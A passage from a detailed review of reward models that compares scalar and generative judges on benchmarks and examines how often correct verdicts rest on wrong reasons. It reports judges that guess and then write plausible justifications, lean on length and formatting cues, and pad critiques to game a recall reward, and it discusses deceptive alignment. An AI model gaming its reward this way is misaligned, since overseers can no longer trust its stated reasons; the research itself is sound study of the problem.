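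RM-R1's JudgeBench score also depends on how one counts. At NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, report the same RM-Bench score for the same model, but 66.0% on JudgeBench instead of 78.8%. Set against the Skywork model's scores, their results by domain are:

| JudgeBench domain | Skywork (scalar) | RM-R1, NVIDIA's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 59.7% | 56.5% |
| Reasoning | 66.3% | 66.3% |
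| Mathematics | 83.9% | 85.7% |
| Code | 50.0% | 73.8% |

On these figures, the reasoning model clearly leads only in code. Neither paper explains the discrepancy, but the both-orders rule is a likely cause. The NVIDIA team tested the rule's effect on RewardAnything-8B, another GenRM, which judged 77.1% of pairs correctly when the better answer came first, 65.1% when it came second, and 62.6% in both orders.

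A newer scalar model, NVIDIA's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, does better still, scoring 73.7% on JudgeBench. That is higher than the GenRMs RM-R1, RewardAnything and R3 (60.9% for R3), but the model is also much larger than all three.

### Comparisons on matched data

The *RLBFF* experiments come closer to a fair test because they include scalar and generative models trained on the same prompts and answers. One pair learned from ordinary preference labels and the other from principles, which are short criteria such as "clarity" or "accuracy of information" that an answer either meets or fails.

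The team had a language model extract the principles from human annotators' written feedback, each with a yes-or-no verdict and a quote of the passage that supported it. The team kept a principle only if all three annotators of an answer had raised something similar, which cut 1.2 million principles to about 100,000.

The scalar model trained on principles reads a prompt, one answer and a principle, and its score is log p(Yes) − log p(No). Although the score uses a language model's word probabilities, the team classes the model as scalar because it writes no reasons and computes only one token. The generative version reasons first and then computes the same score.

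The team also built PrincipleBench to test more than correctness. It contains 487 pairs of answers in which all three annotators agreed that one answer met a principle and the other did not. The principles include clarity, relevance, avoiding repetition and meeting every requirement in the prompt.

| Test | Scalar, preference labels | GenRM, preference labels | Scalar, principles | GenRM, principles |
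|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench: chat | 73.6 | 73.7 | 85.3 | 80.4 |
| RM-Bench: mathematics | 82.7 | 91.4 | 81.9 | 92.0 |
| RM-Bench: code | 66.1 | 75.0 | 70.4 | 77.0 |
| RM-Bench: safety | 91.4 | 90.6 | 96.9 | 95.5 |
| JudgeBench: knowledge | 63.0 | 71.4 | 74.0 | 74.6 |
| JudgeBench: reasoning | 69.4 | 73.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 |
| JudgeBench: mathematics | 82.1 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 85.7 |
| JudgeBench: code | 71.4 | 76.2 | 81.0 | 90.5 |
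| PrincipleBench: overall | 89.5 | 82.1 | 91.6 | 83.8 |

In both pairs of models, the GenRM scores higher in mathematics, code and reasoning. The scalar model scores slightly higher in safety and clearly higher on PrincipleBench, and in chat it either ties or does better. Some of these differences are based on few examples. The JudgeBench subset has 42 code pairs, so the gap between 81.0% and 90.5% is four pairs.

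PrincipleBench gives the strongest result in favour of scalar models. All four scalar models in its tests beat all five GenRMs. The worst scalar model scored 87.5%, and the best GenRM scored 83.8%. That GenRM scores each answer separately, so position bias can't explain its deficit. Its largest losses to its scalar counterpart were on repetition (82.1% against 100%) and relevance (79.7% against 94.9%). It beat its counterpart only on whether the answer used the prompt's language.

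The team suspects that GenRMs focus too much on correctness because they start from reasoning models trained on mathematics and code. That fits the results on repetition and relevance, but it fits less well with the result on accuracy of information, where the GenRM also scored lower, at 84.0% against 89.4%.

RM-Bench also shows that scalar models are less accurate when the worse answer has the more elaborate style. The scalar model trained on preference labels scored 89.2% on easy pairs and 64.2% on these hard ones, a drop of 25 points. The matching GenRM fell by 20 points, from 91.2% to 71.2%. Training on principles helped more than reasoning did here, since the scalar model trained that way fell by only five points, to 80.5%.

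The models are still not perfectly matched. The scalar models build on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and the GenRMs on models with 49 and 32 billion. The team also helps the models trained on principles during the test by giving them a principle suited to each category. When the team gave the scalar model trained on principles "accuracy of information" every time, its score fell from 83.6% to 81.9% on RM-Bench and from 76.3% to 70.9% on JudgeBench.

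### Switching reasoning off in the same model

The cleanest way to test the effect of reasoning is to run the same model with and without it, changing nothing else. Alibaba's open Qwen3 models nearly allow this, because each can answer with or without a long stretch of reasoning. In *Reasoning Is Not Free* (ICML 2026), Zhang and colleagues used three Qwen3 models as judges in both modes. None had been specially trained to judge.

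| Model size | Accuracy, reasoning off | Accuracy, reasoning on | Tokens, compared with off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 70.0% | 78.4% | about 19 times |
| 4 billion | 82.0% | 86.5% | about 6 times |
| 8 billion | 82.2% | 87.9% | about 6 times |

Reasoning helped every model, and the 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning beat the one twice its size without it. But even in the "off" mode, the prompt asks for a short explanation before the verdict, so the experiment compares long reasoning with brief reasons rather than with a scalar model. A comparison with a model that writes no text might come out differently.

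The averages hide large differences between domains. Across JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2, the gains were largest in mathematics and code, where each point gained also required the fewest extra tokens. In safety and knowledge, the gains were small, and in some cases reasoning lowered accuracy. This agrees with the NVIDIA results, although the models and methods differ.

Three cases from the study suggest why. In one, the problem was to find how many times 7 divides the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. With reasoning off, the judge preferred the more detailed solution even though it miscounted the factors of 7 in 49. With reasoning on, the judge counted seven multiples of 7 plus one extra factor from 49, got eight, and chose the other solution. A judge can't recognise the right answer here without calculating it or already knowing it.

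In another case, one answer attributed the colour of Mars to iron oxide and the other to copper oxide. Both modes chose the iron oxide answer, so the longer reasoning used more compute without improving the verdict.

The last was a medical multiple-choice question involving a tuning-fork test. With reasoning off, the judge chose the right answer after a brief comparison. With reasoning on, it criticised that answer for not explaining why a 128 Hz fork is better than a 256 Hz one, concluded that the question was mainly about vibration sense, and chose the wrong answer. More reasoning gave it more chances to bring in irrelevant considerations.

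If reasoning helps only on some requests, a system could save compute by using it only on those. Asking the model to identify them doesn't work, because each Qwen3 judge, when prompted to decide whether it needed to reason about a pair, output yes more than 99% of the time.

A separate router, a small neural network, therefore chooses the mode from numerical summaries of the prompt and answers. Its training maximises the share of correct verdicts while keeping average computation within a set limit. Because real requests may differ from the training data, training also gives extra weight to pairs that the chosen mode gets wrong. At the setting used for the benchmarks, these pairs count about 2.7 times as much as those it gets right.

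The researchers also tested the router on two 8-billion-parameter Llama models, one of which had learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Using the ordinary model for every pair gave 67.3% accuracy, while using the reasoning model for every pair gave 79.9% at 4.1 times the cost. The router was slightly more accurate than the reasoning model alone, at 80.9%, and cost 2.9 times as much as the ordinary model.

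These experiments used small models, and even among those, the larger judges had less room to improve because they were already more accurate without long reasoning. Gains of this size may therefore not carry over to the much larger models that leading developers use.

### Cost, ties and the fineness of scores

Speed and size also matter when choosing between the two kinds of model. A scalar model computes its score in one pass through the network, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that such models can be as small as 350 million parameters. In the *RLBFF* tests, scalar models took less than 0.1 seconds per task, while GenRMs took more than 10 seconds.

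That difference matters most when the model supplies rewards for training. If a developer samples eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts, scoring the 8,000 answers one after another takes under 14 minutes at 0.1 seconds each and over 22 hours at 10 seconds each. Running judgments in parallel shortens both times but doesn't change the ratio. Comparing the answers in pairs multiplies the work again, and *IRPM* (2026) trains a GenRM to score answers one at a time to avoid this overhead.

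Both scalar and generative reward models have trouble with ties. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists ties among the limitations of the Bradley-Terry model, which has no outcome for "equally good". A developer could easily let a GenRM declare a tie, but many must pick a winner. GenRMs that give whole-number scores have the opposite problem, because they can give a 7 to two answers of different quality.

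The guide also objects that a single score forces preferences to be transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. People's preferences don't always follow this rule. A pairwise GenRM can break it, which may reflect real preferences but can also leave three answers in a cycle with no winner.

Scalar scores can take any value, so they can reflect small differences that a whole-number score from 1 to 10 misses. Generative models can recover this precision from their word probabilities. Under the *RLBFF* formula, a judge that gives "Yes" a probability of 90% and "No" 10% produces a score of 2.2. If the probability of "Yes" is 99%, the score is 4.6, although the printed verdict is "Yes" both times. Averaging over many rationales, as Zhang and colleagues do, has a similar effect but takes much more compute.

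### What a reader can inspect

A score for a named principle, as in *RLBFF*, is more informative than an ordinary scalar score because the reader knows which quality the model was assessing. The reader still can't see from the score where the answer fell short.

The evidence suggests that reasoning improves the accuracy of verdicts most in mathematics and code, while scalar models do better on qualities such as relevance and repetition. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the richer output of GenRMs is particularly valuable for creative writing and open-ended instructions, where no program can check the answer. These claims can both be true, because a rationale about a poem may help an editor even if it doesn't make the verdict more reliable, provided that its claims about the poem are true.

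The text also helps when the verdict is wrong. In the tuning-fork case, a doctor reading the long rationale could find where the judge misinterpreted the question. A scalar model that made the same choice would have produced only two scores.

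## How often is a correct verdict backed by the wrong reasons?

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues compare two models' judgments of the "Tips" advertisements. Both o3-mini and the larger o3 chose the same winner as the human experts, but o3-mini gave none of the experts' four reasons, while o3 gave three.

The experts faulted the losing answer for leaving out the product's name, using hashtags and going over 100 characters. They also faulted the winner for ignoring the user's idea of playing a game "in advance". Apart from the heading, o3-mini praised the winner's emoji and its clearly labelled options. o3 wrote that at least two of the losing advertisements were 110–120 characters long and that none of them named the product, Tips. It also wrote that the winner dropped the "in advance" idea but kept to the other constraints better. Of the experts' four reasons, o3 missed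 only the hashtags.

o3 counted correctly. With their hashtags, the four losing advertisements have 119, 105, 90 and 120 characters. Without the hashtags they would all fit, and the user had written only "count limit 100", so even a reason as concrete as this one depends on how one reads the request.

In January and February 2026, three groups published measurements of how often correct verdicts are backed by wrong reasons. All three used pairs from HelpSteer3, which includes written human feedback, but they set different standards for an acceptable rationale.

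### Counting the expert reasons that a judge finds

Wang and colleagues call their procedure MetaJudge. It has four steps:

1. GPT-5 splits the experts' comments on a pair into separate reasons. It keeps concrete problems, merges duplicates, and drops vague remarks and points on which the experts contradict each other.
2. The judge under test lists its own reasons, most important first, and then gives its verdict. Every judge writes the same number of reasons (five, for example), because a longer list would have more chances to hit.
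3. Another model, Qwen3 Plus, scores how well each expert reason matches one of the judge's, from 0 for no match to 1 for a full match. A remark that something is "illogical" gets 0 unless it says where.
4. The two lists are paired off to give the highest total score, with each reason used at most once.

For one pair of answers, the result is

rationale consistency = total score of the matched reasons / number of expert reasons

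and a judge's overall figure is the average over all pairs. In the language of search engines this is recall, the share of what there was to find that the judge found.

The one-to-one rule in the last step stops a judge from getting credit twice for one broad complaint. Suppose the experts gave two reasons, a missing name and excessive length. The judge writes one item that covers both and another that half covers the length. Without the rule, the broad item would score 2 out of 2. Under the rule, it scores 1 for the name only, the other item scores 0.5 for the length, and the judge gets 1.5 out of 2, or 75%.

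In one printed case, a user wanted a story that took characters from the manga *Naruto* to another fictional world. The losing story gave the name Hinata to both a dragon and the *Naruto* character, which the experts found confusing. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash picked the right story and mentioned "a Hinata dragon", but did not explain what was wrong with it, so it received partial credit of 0.25. Its other reasons, such as "better plot", earned nothing, leaving it with 0.25 out of 3, or 8.3%.

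The benchmark contains 1,000 pairs, a quarter each from code, general conversation, multilingual requests, and science and engineering. Each pair has three to seven expert reasons, 4.4 on average. Wang and colleagues tested 19 models on it. Outcome accuracy ranged from about 76% to 82%, and rationale consistency from about 20% to just under 40%. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the best. o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash was also much less consistent than Gemini 3 Pro, at similar accuracy.

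To see whether the ranking held for other annotators and other requests, the team had a separate group of people annotate 350 pairs of creative writing, and kept the 207 on which they agreed. Wang and colleagues give scores for nine models on both sets, including these:

| Judge | HelpSteer3 pairs | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 29.3% | 25.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.8% | 33.2% |
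| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.2% | 30.3% |
| GPT-4o | 25.3% | 22.2% |
| o3-mini | 20.5% | 17.7% |

The two rankings are similar, with a rank correlation of 0.85, though GPT-5 drops from first to third. The ranking hardly depends on which model does the matching. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced Qwen3 Plus, the scores were almost the same.

A rationale consistency of 40% means that the judge found the equivalent of fewer than two of the four or so reasons that the experts listed, not that 60% of correct verdicts rest on wrong reasons. If the experts listed four flaws, a judge that names only the decisive one gets 25%, and so does a judge that names only a minor one. The average also includes pairs on which the verdict was wrong. MetaJudge is therefore better for comparing judges than for estimating how often a correct verdict is poorly supported.

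Wang and colleagues describe the low scores of accurate models as "deceptive alignment". The term usually refers to a model that strategically behaves as its developers want during training so that it can pursue other goals later, and the works they cite for it, by Hubinger and colleagues in 2019 and Joe Carlsmith in 2023, are about that danger. Nothing in o3-mini's judgment points to a strategy. A judge that has learned to favour tidy headings will often pick the right answer for a poor reason without having a goal to hide. Lai and colleagues' term, "spurious correctness", describes the finding without implying a motive.

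### Checking each rationale for the deciding reason

For R-Align, Lai and colleagues graded each rationale as pass or fail. In one example, a user writes that a presentation went terribly and that they froze in front of everyone. One answer offers sympathy in a bulleted list, and the other explains the amygdala's role in public speaking anxiety. A GenRM correctly chooses the sympathetic answer, but only because a bulleted list is easier to scan. Its rationale fails because the deciding factor in the reference rationale is empathy.

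A meta-judge makes this comparison. It reads the reference rationale and extracts the factors that decided the verdict, ignoring boilerplate. It then checks whether the GenRM's rationale explicitly names them. Different wording is fine, but the rationale fails if it stays vague, invents a problem, or contradicts the reference. Two figures follow from the results:

spurious correctness = correct verdicts with a failed rationale / all correct verdicts

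fidelity score = correct verdicts with a passed rationale / all pairs

The fidelity score therefore equals accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness). Qwen3-14B, for example, picked the right answer in 74.1% of the HelpSteer3 pairs, which would be 741 correct verdicts out of 1,000. The meta-judge failed 40.0% of the rationales for those verdicts, or about 296. That leaves 445 correct verdicts whose rationales passed, for a fidelity score of 44.5%.

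| Judge, on HelpSteer3 | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5, thinking | 76.0% | 11.7% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 12.4% | 68.6% |
| RM-R1 32B, built on Qwen | 75.1% | 32.9% | 50.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5% | 37.9% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| RM-R1 32B, built on a DeepSeek-R1 imitator | 73.2% | 50.7% | 36.1% |
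| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 30.6% |

RRM-32B, the larger of the two judges from *Reward Reasoning Model*, was slightly more accurate than Qwen3-14B, but well over half of its correct verdicts came with a failed rationale. Policies trained with RRM-32B turned out very differently from those trained with Qwen3-14B. GPT-5 with thinking was only 1.3 points more accurate than RRM-32B, but its fidelity score was more than twice as high.

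Of the two RM-R1 models, only the Qwen version had the imitation stage. That might explain some of the gap between 32.9% and 50.7%, but the two were also trained from different starting models.

Lai and colleagues report that more capable models give spurious reasons less often. Across the whole range that is true, but size alone is a poor guide. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion parameters, had a rate of 37.9%, against 34.9% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that reasons at length. They also credit long reasoning with lowering the rate. Four pairs of models in their results allow that comparison:

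| Model, on HelpSteer3 | Spurious correctness without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.5% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.7% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.8% | 34.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 29.5% |

With thinking, DeepSeek-V3.2 became slightly more accurate on all three benchmarks, but a larger share of its correct verdicts were poorly supported. The paper's discussion mentions the three models that improved on this second measure but omits DeepSeek-V3.2.

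The other benchmarks are RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference, a set of human choices between chatbot answers. Every judge had a lower rate on RewardBench 2 than on HelpSteer3. RRM-32B's rate fell from 59.0% to 36.7%, for example, and GPT-OSS-120B's from 37.9% to 16.2%. Many RewardBench 2 pairs are decided by a factual error or a broken instruction, which is probably easier to name than a difference in tone. On PPE-Preference, RRM-32B's rate was 62.4%.

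### Comparing critiques with human ones

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang and colleagues, a different team at Alibaba from the one behind MetaJudge, compared the judge's critique directly with the human comments. Their method, RM-NLHF, has a language model extract the core arguments from both texts, leaving out quibbles, and then measures the overlap with the F1 score:

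F1 = 2 × shared arguments / (arguments in the judge's critique + arguments in the human critique)

The F1 score falls when the judge misses a human argument or adds one the human didn't make. When RM-NLHF uses this score as a training reward, a critique passes if it scores above 0.5. Suppose a person made three core arguments and the judge made four, two of which match the person's. F1 is 4/7, or 0.57, and the critique passes. If the judge added one more argument that the person didn't make, F1 would be exactly 0.5 (4/8), and the critique would fail.

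The second penalty discourages the judge from writing too many critiques. In early training runs, the team rewarded recall alone, and the judge learned to write far too many because extra critiques couldn't lower its reward. MetaJudge avoids this problem during testing by fixing the number of reasons.

On the HelpSteer3 validation set, 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with flawed critiques, as did 33.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44.2% of those from the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1. Some of these flaws are plain mistakes. In one illustrative example, the judge correctly picks the better of two answers about the causes of the French Revolution, but it prefers that answer for its structure and wrongly writes that both are factually correct. According to the human critique, the other answer contains historical inaccuracies.

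The reverse case is rare. When the verdict was wrong, the critique almost never passed.

The team ran the same kind of test on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and found hardly any correct answers with invalid reasoning. They attribute the difference to the number of possible answers. A guess between two answers is right half the time, while a guess at a whole number below 1,000 is right once in a thousand tries, so a correct number is strong evidence that the reasoning was sound. True-or-false and multiple-choice questions are also easy to guess correctly, so developers often remove them from mathematical training data or rewrite them.

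The explanation is convincing but incomplete, because the two tests aren't equally strict. A proof that takes an unusual route can still be checked line by line, whereas a critique gets a lower F1 if it makes a sound point that the human commentator left out. This difference in marking may explain some of the gap between "hardly any" and 26–44%.

### When a mismatch isn't a mistake

All three measures count agreement with a reference, but there can be more than one good reason for a verdict. In the failed presentation example, the sympathetic answer also advises the user to wait until tomorrow to analyse what went wrong. A judge could defensibly prefer the answer for that advice, but a meta-judge looking for empathy might well fail the judge's reasoning.

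A valid reason can be left out of the reference list, as happened in one MetaJudge case. A user claimed that "Geoffrey Hurd" had admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. Her cabinet included a Geoffrey Howe and a Douglas Hurd, and the losing answer assumed that the user meant Howe. One of the human evaluators commented that Hurd's first name was Douglas, but GPT-5 discarded this as extraneous when it split the comments into reasons. When GPT-5 was later tested as a judge, its reasons included the objection that the answer had turned to Howe and overlooked Douglas Hurd. This objection matched nothing on the list. It did not lower GPT-5's score, because recall ignores extra reasons, but it would have done so under F1.

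The expert list in that case has three reasons: an unsupported claim that Howe had called himself "mesmerized", a failure to refute the user's claim, and an irrelevant digression about metaphors. The list pools comments from three evaluators, and none of them made all three points in the comments that the paper prints. One raised the unsupported claim and the digression, and would have got about 67% if scored as a judge. Another raised only the unsupported claim, for a score of about 33%. The third came close to the point about refuting the user but made neither of the others, for a score of at most 33%. A single case proves little, but it suggests that 40% may be closer to one careful human's score than it sounds.

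Lai and colleagues accept that different lines of reasoning can support the same verdict, but they consider this problem more theoretical than practical because strong models rarely fail their test. GPT-5's reasoning agrees with the references in 88% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 and 97% of those on RewardBench 2, which they argue would not happen if the references were arbitrary. They conclude that for good preference data, the deciding reason is objective enough to grade reasoning against.

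GPT-5's agreement with the references shows that strong language models give the same deciding reasons, since OpenAI built GPT-5 and a Google model wrote the references. It doesn't show whether people would give those reasons too. The references for RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference contain no human reasons. Those for HelpSteer3 do, and every strong model agrees with them somewhat less than with the other two sets.

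The human comments also have limits. RM-NLHF warns that people in different regions or cultures may prefer different answers, in which case critiques from HelpSteer3 would be a poor standard. MetaJudge notes that each new domain or language would need expert annotation of similar quality, which is expensive.

### Gemini as author, examiner and candidate

A more specific problem with R-Align is that Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference rationales, judged whether other rationales matched them, and was also one of the models tested. It had the lowest rate of spurious correctness on all three benchmarks: 5.6% on HelpSteer3, 1.7% on RewardBench 2 and 1.6% on PPE-Preference.

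How much this matters depends on where the references came from. For HelpSteer3, Gemini 3 Pro merged the comments of three human reviewers into one rationale, and was told to treat their findings as true and not to evaluate the answers afresh. The other two benchmarks record only which answer won, so Gemini was told the winner and had to explain after the fact why it was better, as in STaR.

The 1.6% on PPE-Preference is the least informative of the three figures. As a judge, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the human label on 62.7% of the pairs, and its rate of spurious correctness covers only those. For each one, it explained the same preference twice, once as the judge and once in writing the reference, then compared the two explanations, which nearly always matched, as one would expect. On the other 37.3%, it had to write a reference favouring an answer it had rejected as a judge. Those pairs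 don't count towards its own rate, but they count towards the rate of any other judge that agreed with the label on them.

The HelpSteer3 figure of 5.6% is harder to dismiss, because the reasons originally came from people. Gemini 3 Pro also ranked among the best in MetaJudge, where human experts provided the reasons and a Qwen model did the matching. So its lead in R-Align probably reflects both real ability and some advantage from marking its own work, though these experiments can't show how much each contributes.

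The other two studies have the same problem in milder form. GPT-5 prepared the expert reasons for MetaJudge and then scored 35.9%, the highest of the nine models in the comparison across domains. On the creative writing pairs, where Gemini 3 Flash tidied up the human comments instead, GPT-5 fell behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The change of subject could explain that drop just as well as the change in which model prepared the reasons. In RM-NLHF, Gemini 2.5 Pro measured the overlap between critiques, including its own.

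Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of correct verdicts with wrong reasons is 12.4% in R-Align and 26.1% in RM-NLHF, though both used pairs from the same dataset. This is probably partly because RM-NLHF marks more strictly. R-Align passes a rationale that names the deciding factor among several other points, as long as it doesn't invent problems or contradict the reference. RM-NLHF would mark the same rationale down for the extra points. The studies also used different prompts and examiners.

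Leniency alone does not seem to explain R-Align's lower rates, because it should lower them for every model. R-Align reports 50.7% for the 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 built on a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, while RM-NLHF reports 44.2% for the 7-billion-parameter version, which is the less accurate judge. The two measures seem to differ in how they rank the models as well as in the rates they give. One possible reason is that a Gemini model recognises another Gemini model's reasoning more easily, but nobody has tested this directly.

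### How well the automatic checks agree with people

Each team compared its automatic marking with human judgment on a small sample. For R-Align, annotators judged whether Qwen3-14B's rationale was consistent with the reference on 53 HelpSteer3 pairs where the model had picked the right answer. Gemini 3 Pro's decisions had an F1 score of 0.90 against the annotators' decisions.

The meta-judge's F1 score of 0.90 is less impressive than it sounds. About 60% of Qwen3-14B's rationales pass on this benchmark, so if F1 is computed for the "pass" class, a meta-judge that passed everything would already score 0.75, and a score of 0.90 allows roughly six wrong decisions out of 53. An error of this size can't explain the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro's 12.4% and RRM-32B's 59.0%, but it does make the exact value of a rate like 5.6% doubtful.

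The annotators also saw the reference and judged only whether the rationale agreed with it. They could therefore catch a careless comparison of the two, but not a poor reference or a good reason missing from it. The sample included no pairs from RewardBench 2 or PPE-Preference, where Gemini 3 Pro had written the references from the label alone.

The MetaJudge team inspected 93 of the lists GPT-5 had made and found that they faithfully reflected the experts' comments. This inspection was a check on the first step of the procedure, but it does not show whether the lists are complete.

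The RM-NLHF team ran the most useful check of the three, although it covers only 49 pairs. They labelled each critique by hand according to whether it correctly identified the problems in the answers, which doesn't require it to repeat the human comments. Then they tried several automatic methods and counted how often each one agreed with the hand labels:

| Model doing the check | No human critique | F1 on all human arguments | F1 on core human arguments |
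|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.5% | 85.7% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 49.0% | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.5% | 75.5% | 73.5% |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the F1 score on core arguments agreed with the hand labels on 45 of the 49 critiques. The worry about alternative reasons is sound in principle, but it affected at most a few of these cases. Because the sample is small, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 81% to 97%.

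In the column without a human critique, the model read the request, the answers and the judge's critique, and had to say whether the critique was correct. GPT-5-mini agreed with the hand labels about half the time, and GPT-4o-mini did much worse than chance. When given human arguments to compare against, both were right in roughly three-quarters of cases or more. A modest model can compare two lists of reasons but can't reliably recognise a bad rationale on its own, which is a practical problem because most preference datasets include no human reasons.

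## Why do the reasons drift away from the user's request?

Most preference datasets contain no human reasons, so most GenRMs are rewarded during training only for their verdicts. In three experiments published in 2026, researchers compared a model's rationales before and after this outcome-only training. On familiar kinds of pairs, the accuracy of the verdicts stayed about the same or improved slightly. But in most cases, the rationales moved further from the reasons that people or reference judges gave.

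Researchers have proposed several causes. A judge can easily pick the better of two answers by luck, and training rewards a lucky pick as much as a well-reasoned one. Preference data also contain cues, such as length and formatting, that often predict the preferred answer regardless of what the user asked for. And some judges are trained on rationales that a model wrote to defend a verdict it had already been given.

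### Luck when there are only two verdicts

Wang and colleagues argued in their work on RM-NLHF that lucky guesses are common because there are only two possible verdicts. If a judge finds the deciding reason in 30% of pairs and flips a coin for the rest, it gets the 30% right plus half of the other 70%, so 65% of its verdicts match the label. Lucky guesses account for 35 of every 65 correct verdicts, or 54%.

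Now suppose a model with the same ability faces problems with 1,000 equally likely answers. Guessing adds only 0.07 points to its 30%, so about 0.2% of its correct answers are lucky. In general, if the judge finds the reason with probability p and otherwise guesses among k answers,

unsound share of correct verdicts = (1 − p) / (1 − p + k × p)

Asking the judge to pick the best of four answers would lower the share from 54% to 37%. Doubling p to 60% while keeping two answers would lower it to 25%.

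For two answers, the formula reduces to (1 − accuracy) / accuracy, so it can be set against the rates that Lai and colleagues measured on HelpSteer3:

| Judge | Accuracy | Unsound share expected from coin flips | Spurious correctness measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 28% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 35% | 40.0% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 34% | 59.0% |

Random guessing nearly explains Qwen3-14B's results, but not those of the other two models. If Gemini 3 Pro's wrong verdicts were failed guesses, it should have made about as many lucky guesses, but it made fewer. Many of its errors were therefore probably real disagreements with the annotators, although its low rate of lucky guesses also reflects the advantage of grading its own work.

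RRM-32B has the opposite problem. It reaches 74.7% accuracy with few sound rationales, so it would have to choose correctly in about 64% of the pairs where it misses the deciding reason. Unless the meta-judge rejected many sound rationales, something other than the deciding reason was helping the model choose.

### The same reward for luck and for checking

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, analyses outcome-only rewards mathematically by splitting the reward that developers want into two parts:

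R_true = R_train + R_missing

Here R_train rewards the right answer, and R_missing would reward sound reasoning. If several ways of reaching the right answer earn the same R_train, a model can use any of them and still be optimal under R_train. Xu proves that such a model is strictly worse on R_true if, at some point it actually reaches, another step that is equally good under R_train would have earned more R_missing. One low-effort way to reach the answer is to guess it and then write a plausible justification. Xu calls a model that does this a "clever slacker".

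The proof shows that a model can behave this way and still maximise its training reward, but not that training will push a model towards such behaviour. Pure guessing earns less reward than finding the reason. The judge that finds the reason 30% of the time, and otherwise guesses, earns an average reward of 0.65. Its sound judgments earn 1, which is 0.35 above the average, while its guesses earn 0.5 on average, or 0.15 below. Over many pairs, GRPO therefore pushes the judge towards finding the reason, even though more than half of the judgments it reinforces are unsound. Lucky successes add noise to the training signal, as Wang and colleagues say, but they can't explain a steady decline, which requires a shortcut that earns about as much reward as checking.

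Noisy labels make such shortcuts competitive with careful checking. Suppose a second annotator would reverse a quarter of the labels. A judge that always identifies the correct deciding reason might then match only 75% of them, while a judge that picks the better-formatted answer might match 70% without counting characters or tracing through code. If the careful judge sometimes makes mistakes when it checks, it can lose its five-point lead or even do worse than the shortcut.

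These figures are invented, but MetaJudge reports a similar conclusion from its own training runs. Wang and colleagues suggest that careful checking correlates only weakly with the reward, so the model replaces laborious verification with easier cues.

### Cues that work whatever the user asked

In the dinner recipe example, the deciding fact is that the noodles contain peanuts. Peanuts will matter in hardly any other pair in a training set, but many pairs will contain one answer that is longer or has neater steps. Training reinforces the words that led up to each correct verdict, so it can reinforce a phrase like "clear and comprehensive" on thousands of pairs and the remark about peanuts on only one. This may partly explain why rationales drift towards remarks that would suit any request.

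The vocabulary of trained judges fits this account. Wang and colleagues counted the different adjectives and verbs in critiques of the HelpSteer3 validation pairs. Their outcome-only judge used 1,633, while a judge also rewarded for agreeing with human critiques used 4,436. The outcome-only judge used "comprehensive", "clear", "engaging" and "helpful" more often, while the other made more use of "incorrect", "unusable" and "unrelated". This compares two trained models, so it doesn't show how the vocabulary changed during training. The count also depends on how much each judge wrote.

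*UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in labelled text, shows how common such cues are. It searched RewardBench 2 using only the answers and their labels, without a reward model. In the subset on whether answers stay on topic, nine of the ten strongest predictors of the label were features other than particular words, mainly length and formatting. The main predictor was the use of headings in the subset on factual errors, and a teacher-like opening in mathematics.

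In the safety subset, apologetic refusals strongly predicted the label, with an odds ratio of 161. An odds ratio compares the odds of a label when a feature is present with the odds when it is absent, so a value of 1 means the feature is uninformative. But refusing may be the right response to a dangerous request, so a strong predictor isn't always a bad reason. RewardBench 2 is also a test set, and the search doesn't show that any judge uses these cues. In the on-topic subset, long, formatted answers tended to lose, so a judge that had learned elsewhere to favour them would do badly there.

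Bad labels seem to make models rely more on length. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained scalar reward models on human preference pairs after swapping the winner and loser in up to half of them. The correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16 with clean labels and 0.39 with half of them swapped, though the paper used a different correlation measure for each figure. Labels that are swapped half the time are pure noise and can't teach a model that longer is better, so the preference for length must come from somewhere else, perhaps from the language model used to initialize the reward model. Nobody has repeated this test with GenRMs.

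In *RightDiff*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence that a GenRM picks up cues during outcome-only training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to imitate structured comparisons, then trained it further on verdicts alone. In the second stage, its accuracy rose from 84.2% to 85.4% on RewardBench but fell from 73.5% to 71.8% on RM-Bench, where the worse answer sometimes has the more elaborate style. Greater reliance on style would produce this pattern, but both changes are small and come from a single training run.

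### Reasons written for a known winner

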